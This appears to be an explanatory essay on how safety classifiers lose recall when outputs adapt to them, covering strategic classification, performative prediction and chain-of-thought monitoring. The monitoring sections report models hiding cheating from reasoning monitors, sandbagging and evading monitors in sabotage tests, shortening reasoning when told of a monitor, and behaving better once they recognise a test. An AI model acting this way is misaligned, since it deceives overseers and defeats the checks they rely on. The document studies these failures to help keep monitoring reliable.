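Outputs can change in response to the classifier even if nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose an AI system produces 100 unsafe outputs, 80 of type A and 20 of type B. The classifier catches every type A output and no type B output, so its recall is 80%. The developer then trains the system to avoid the kind of output the classifier flagged, which removes 90% of type A outputs and leaves type B unchanged.

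The system now produces 8 unsafe outputs of type A and 20 of type B. Ignoring false alarms, alerts have fallen by 90%, from 80 to 8, but unsafe outputs have fallen by only 72%, from 100 to 28. Recall has dropped from 80% to 8/28, or 29%. A developer who assumes recall is still 80% will estimate that only 10 unsafe outputs remain.

The training removed what the classifier could detect, so most of what remains is what it can't detect. An operator who suspends the accounts of flagged users would see a similar effect, because the users whose requests the classifier misses would stay. In general, if the classifier's recall was r and training removes a share q of the outputs it catches,

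new recall = r × (1 − q) / (1 − r × q)

A better classifier suffers less. With an original recall of 95% and the same 90% removed, recall falls to 66%.

Training might also turn some type A outputs into type B, for example by changing their wording without changing their content. The number of correct alerts would not reveal this:

| Share of removed type A outputs that return as type B | Correct alerts | Unsafe outputs | Recall |
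|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| A quarter | 8 | 46 | 17% |
| All | 8 | 100 | 8% |

False alarms can hide even the drop in correct alerts. With 5,000 false alarms, as at the middle threshold, a drop from 80 correct alerts to 8 would reduce total alerts only from 5,080 to 5,008.

### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues studied deliberate adaptation, using spam as their test case. In their model, an adversary can alter spam but not legitimate mail. Each alteration has a cost, and the adversary makes the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, provided that cost is less than the message is worth. The share of spam and the distribution of legitimate mail stay the same, but what spam looks like changes, so the data are not stationary.

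Their main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. It treated wrongly flagging a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message. A standard naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. It still wrongly flagged only 2 legitimate messages, so an operator who checked only the false positive rate would not have noticed the change.

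Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that computes the adversary's best response and adjusts for it. It missed 93 spam messages and raised no false alarms. The recovery was less complete when the adversary replaced words with synonyms. In that case, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164. These results assume that each side knows the other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but they think both sides could make a rough guess.

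When the game with added words was repeated, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Words that the adversary added became signs of spam, so the adversary stopped using them, and after a while the filter treated them as innocent again.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give a more general model. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and can then change the features the classifier uses, at a cost. Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success but is easy for parents to change. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change its features if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

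Jury can allow for this by setting a stricter standard. Suppose the school wants families that start with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will then buy up to 19 books to qualify, because 20 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth to it. If the school requires 69 books, exactly the families that started with 50 or more will qualify.

An operator of an output classifier could likewise lower the threshold to allow for adaptation, but this would flag more harmless outputs. The school doesn't have this problem because the families it wants to admit also buy books, whereas most users with harmless requests don't know about the threshold and won't adjust to it. Suppose the 60 unsafe outputs caught at the strict threshold now scored just above the middle one. The operator could still catch them by switching to the middle threshold, but false alarms would rise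 from 500 to 5,000.

How much someone gives up by changing a feature matters a great deal in this model. In experiments on fake reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they misjudged how much spammers would give up and there was little gaming. For AI outputs, this favours classifiers that look for harmful content over ones that rely on style, since an output that loses its harmful content is no longer unsafe.

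Finding Jury's best classifier can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for cases in which the cost of moving from x to y has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

For general costs, even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist.

They also argue that keeping a classifier secret isn't a reliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn about it from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models a secret classifier that contestants have to estimate from data.

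### Stable and optimal classifiers

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework that covers both deliberate adaptation and cases like the example of types A and B, where nobody adapted deliberately. It requires only that the data depend on which model is in use. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the framework assumes that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model, instead of describing what people want.

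Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of outputs once that classifier is in use. Its performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A classifier is optimal if no other classifier has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the outputs that follow its own deployment.
- A classifier is stable if no other classifier has a lower loss on the outputs that follow its deployment, so retraining on those outputs changes nothing.

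Their example is a forecast that affects a coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the forecaster chooses θ:

forecast = 1/2 + θ × X

chance of heads = 1/2 + μ × X + ε × θ × X

Here μ is the feature's own effect, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared-error loss, a forecaster who ignores this influence chooses θ = μ. The stable choice is μ / (1 − ε), and the optimal one is μ / (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the three values are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33.

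A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and keeps retraining gets 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. The average error there is 0.1875, compared with 0.1833 for the optimal forecast, which exaggerates the feature's effect and so makes the coin more predictable. Operators should likewise be wary of low error in a classifier, since it may only mean that the outputs have become easier to classify, and they could be just as harmful.

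Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable solution if

ε < γ / β

In this general result, ε is the most the output distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and its slope must change by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable solution by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, five rounds leave no more than about 3% of the original distance.

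If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 with each retraining, much like the spam filter. They also simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could adjust three of the ten features used to score them. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

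A stable classifier isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal solutions are close together when the data respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining converges because ε is below γ/β, but it reaches the solution with the highest performative risk.

Neural networks don't generally satisfy the curvature condition in terms of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as responding to the network's predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. This is a reason to keep old type A examples after type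 A has become rare, so that the classifier can still detect them.

All these results assume that the operator can draw labelled samples from the current outputs, including the unsafe ones the classifier misses. An operator who labels only what the classifier flags will never label a type B output. Retraining would then appear to have converged, even though the data would contain none of the 20 misses. The theory also assumes that the same classifier always leads to the same outputs, which is false if attackers learn over time.

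### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers run monitors on this text, and a model's monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect misbehaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rated whether a person could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. But the method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that deliberately evade a monitor.

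Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in March 2025 that resembles the example of types A and B. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

Developers can also create this pressure by accident. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the transcripts given to LLM graders, which helped determine the reward, included the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitorability. The effect therefore seems to depend on how strong and direct the pressure is.

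OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) compared a range of models and found most fairly easy to monitor. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability.

GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, did worse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI says its findings come largely from adversarial tests like these.

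Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which measure it as a monitor's recall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone are unlikely to explain the decrease.

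Lower recall makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If all flags were correct,

change in misbehaviour = change in flags / change in recall

If the monitor's recall had fallen from 80% for Sol to 60% for Astra, half as many flags would mean a third less misbehaviour. If it had fallen to 40%, misbehaviour would not have decreased. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned based on several evaluations, and this may well be right, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of better alignment than it looks.

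It is also unclear how much of the change is adaptation to the classifier. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the model's reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI researchers objected to the alarm about this and said the company had limited the use of such reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that such designs would limit what a monitor can observe even without training pressure. The decrease would then come from the updated model.

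In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to the system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and were less likely to act covertly when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

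Suppose a model recognises a share s of tests and always behaves well in those. Then

rate in tests = (1 − s) × rate in deployment

If the model recognises three-quarters of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% means a rate of 1.6% in deployment. An operator who takes the base rate from such tests would set the threshold too high. The unsafe outputs would also be a biased sample for measuring recall, because they come only from tests the model didn't recognise.

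### Whether to train on the flags

The example of types A and B suggests that training on a classifier's flags may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose the classifier also blocks whatever it flags. Before training, it blocks 80 unsafe outputs and misses 20. After training, it blocks 8 and still misses 20. But if a quarter of the 72 type A outputs that training removed return as type B, the classifier misses 38, so training has made things worse.

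Training on flags is more useful if the classifier can't block outputs in time, because training then prevents harm that blocking would not. It is also more useful if the system generalizes from type A and produces less of type B. If type B fell by half, only 10 unsafe outputs would get through. The case for training therefore depends mainly on how it affects the number of unsafe outputs that the classifier misses, which can't be measured from the flags.

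*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that a misalignment detector should be kept out of training and used only to reject finished models. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer tries methods at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' theorem. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance is probably still about 10%.

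Rejecting models is expensive. Only 18% would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. According to the post, the benefit also depends on how many models are aligned and how much more likely those are to pass. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that training methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

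*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that developers should train on some and keep others in reserve. This seems more practical than a complete ban on training on such measures. Developers get no benefit from a detector if they never act on its results, but repeatedly adjusting the training until the detector stops flagging outputs also optimises against it, although more slowly than training on it directly.

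### Keeping recall measurable

A developer who does train on flags can reserve a second classifier for audits. If the second classifier catches 80% of type A and 50% of type B, it flags 74 of the original 100 unsafe outputs and about 16 of the 28 that remain after training. Its alerts fall by 78%, which is much closer to the true reduction of 72% than the first classifier's 90%.

A second classifier is a useful check only if it misses different things from the first. If it also missed all of type B, its alerts would fall by 90% too, and the agreement would be falsely reassuring. Two classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to share blind spots. A developer can test for this by training a model against one classifier and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the misbehaviour that remains. Monitors that rely on different evidence are more likely to miss different things.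 OpenAI concludes from its Astra results that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

The most direct evidence comes from new unsafe outputs found without using the classifier, for example by labelling random outputs. Ten can be enough to detect a large drop in recall. If the classifier catches four or fewer of the ten, recall is almost certainly no longer 80%, because the probability of a result that low at 80% recall is only 0.6%. If recall has fallen to 29%, the probability is about 87%.

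But if the 28 remaining unsafe outputs are spread over a million, the operator would have to label about 360,000 random outputs to find ten of them. Sampling by classifier score would require fewer labels but could miss type B, and red-teaming wouldn't produce the types in the same proportions as real traffic.

Reporting recall for each type, and especially the lowest, partly solves the problem of proportions. In the example, overall recall falls from 80% to 29%, while recall stays at 100% for type A and 0% for type B. Someone who had seen the figure for type B before training would have known where the weakness was. Since overall recall is an average of the recalls for each type, it can't fall below the lowest one, however the mix changes:

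recall ≥ lowest rⱼ

This protects only against shifts between types that the operator has tested, and only if adaptation doesn't change what those types look like. It also takes many labels. The calculation is the same as for certifying a cap on false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that recall on a type is at least 95% requires 59 unsafe outputs of that type, all caught by the classifier, so ten types would require 590.

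Developers can also train a classifier to do well on the type of unsafe output it detects worst. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes retraining methods that seek a stable solution while protecting under-represented groups. A natural extension would treat each type of unsafe output as a group, but it would not protect types that have no labelled examples.

### Which cost calculations still hold

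When outputs change in response to the classifier, a miss is still as bad relative to a false alarm as it was before, so the threshold on a single output's probability of being unsafe stays the same. But that probability has to be up to date. The threshold also leaves out effects beyond the single output, such as an attacker learning from the flag or the developer changing how the model is trained, which can be harmful or beneficial.

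A cap on the false positive rate also remains usable as long as safe outputs don't change. That is plausible when only attackers adapt, but less so after the AI is trained on the classifier's flags, because this training can change harmless answers too.

Comparisons between thresholds on a recorded test set are no longer reliable. They assume that every threshold would face the same outputs, so that choosing one only means choosing a point on a fixed ROC curve. With adaptation, the number of unsafe outputs and the recall both depend on the threshold in use. If U(t) is the number of unsafe outputs when the operator uses threshold t, r(t) and f(t) are the recall and false positive rate that result, and S is the number of safe outputs, the total cost in false-alarm units is

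k × U(t) × (1 − r(t)) + S × f(t)

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the earlier figures were 25,000 units for the middle threshold and 40,500 for the strict one. Suppose outputs adapt more to the middle threshold, so that its recall falls from 80% to 60% while the strict threshold's recall stays at 60%. The middle threshold then costs 45,000 units, more than the strict one. It costs less only if its recall stays above 64.5%.

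Adaptation can also help the operator. If the middle threshold discourages so many attempts that only 50 unsafe outputs remain, a recall of 60% means 20 misses, and the cost returns to 25,000. The operator can't use recorded scores to tell which case applies. Finding out would take a trial of both thresholds on comparable traffic, long enough for users to react, with labels for some of the outputs that neither threshold flags.
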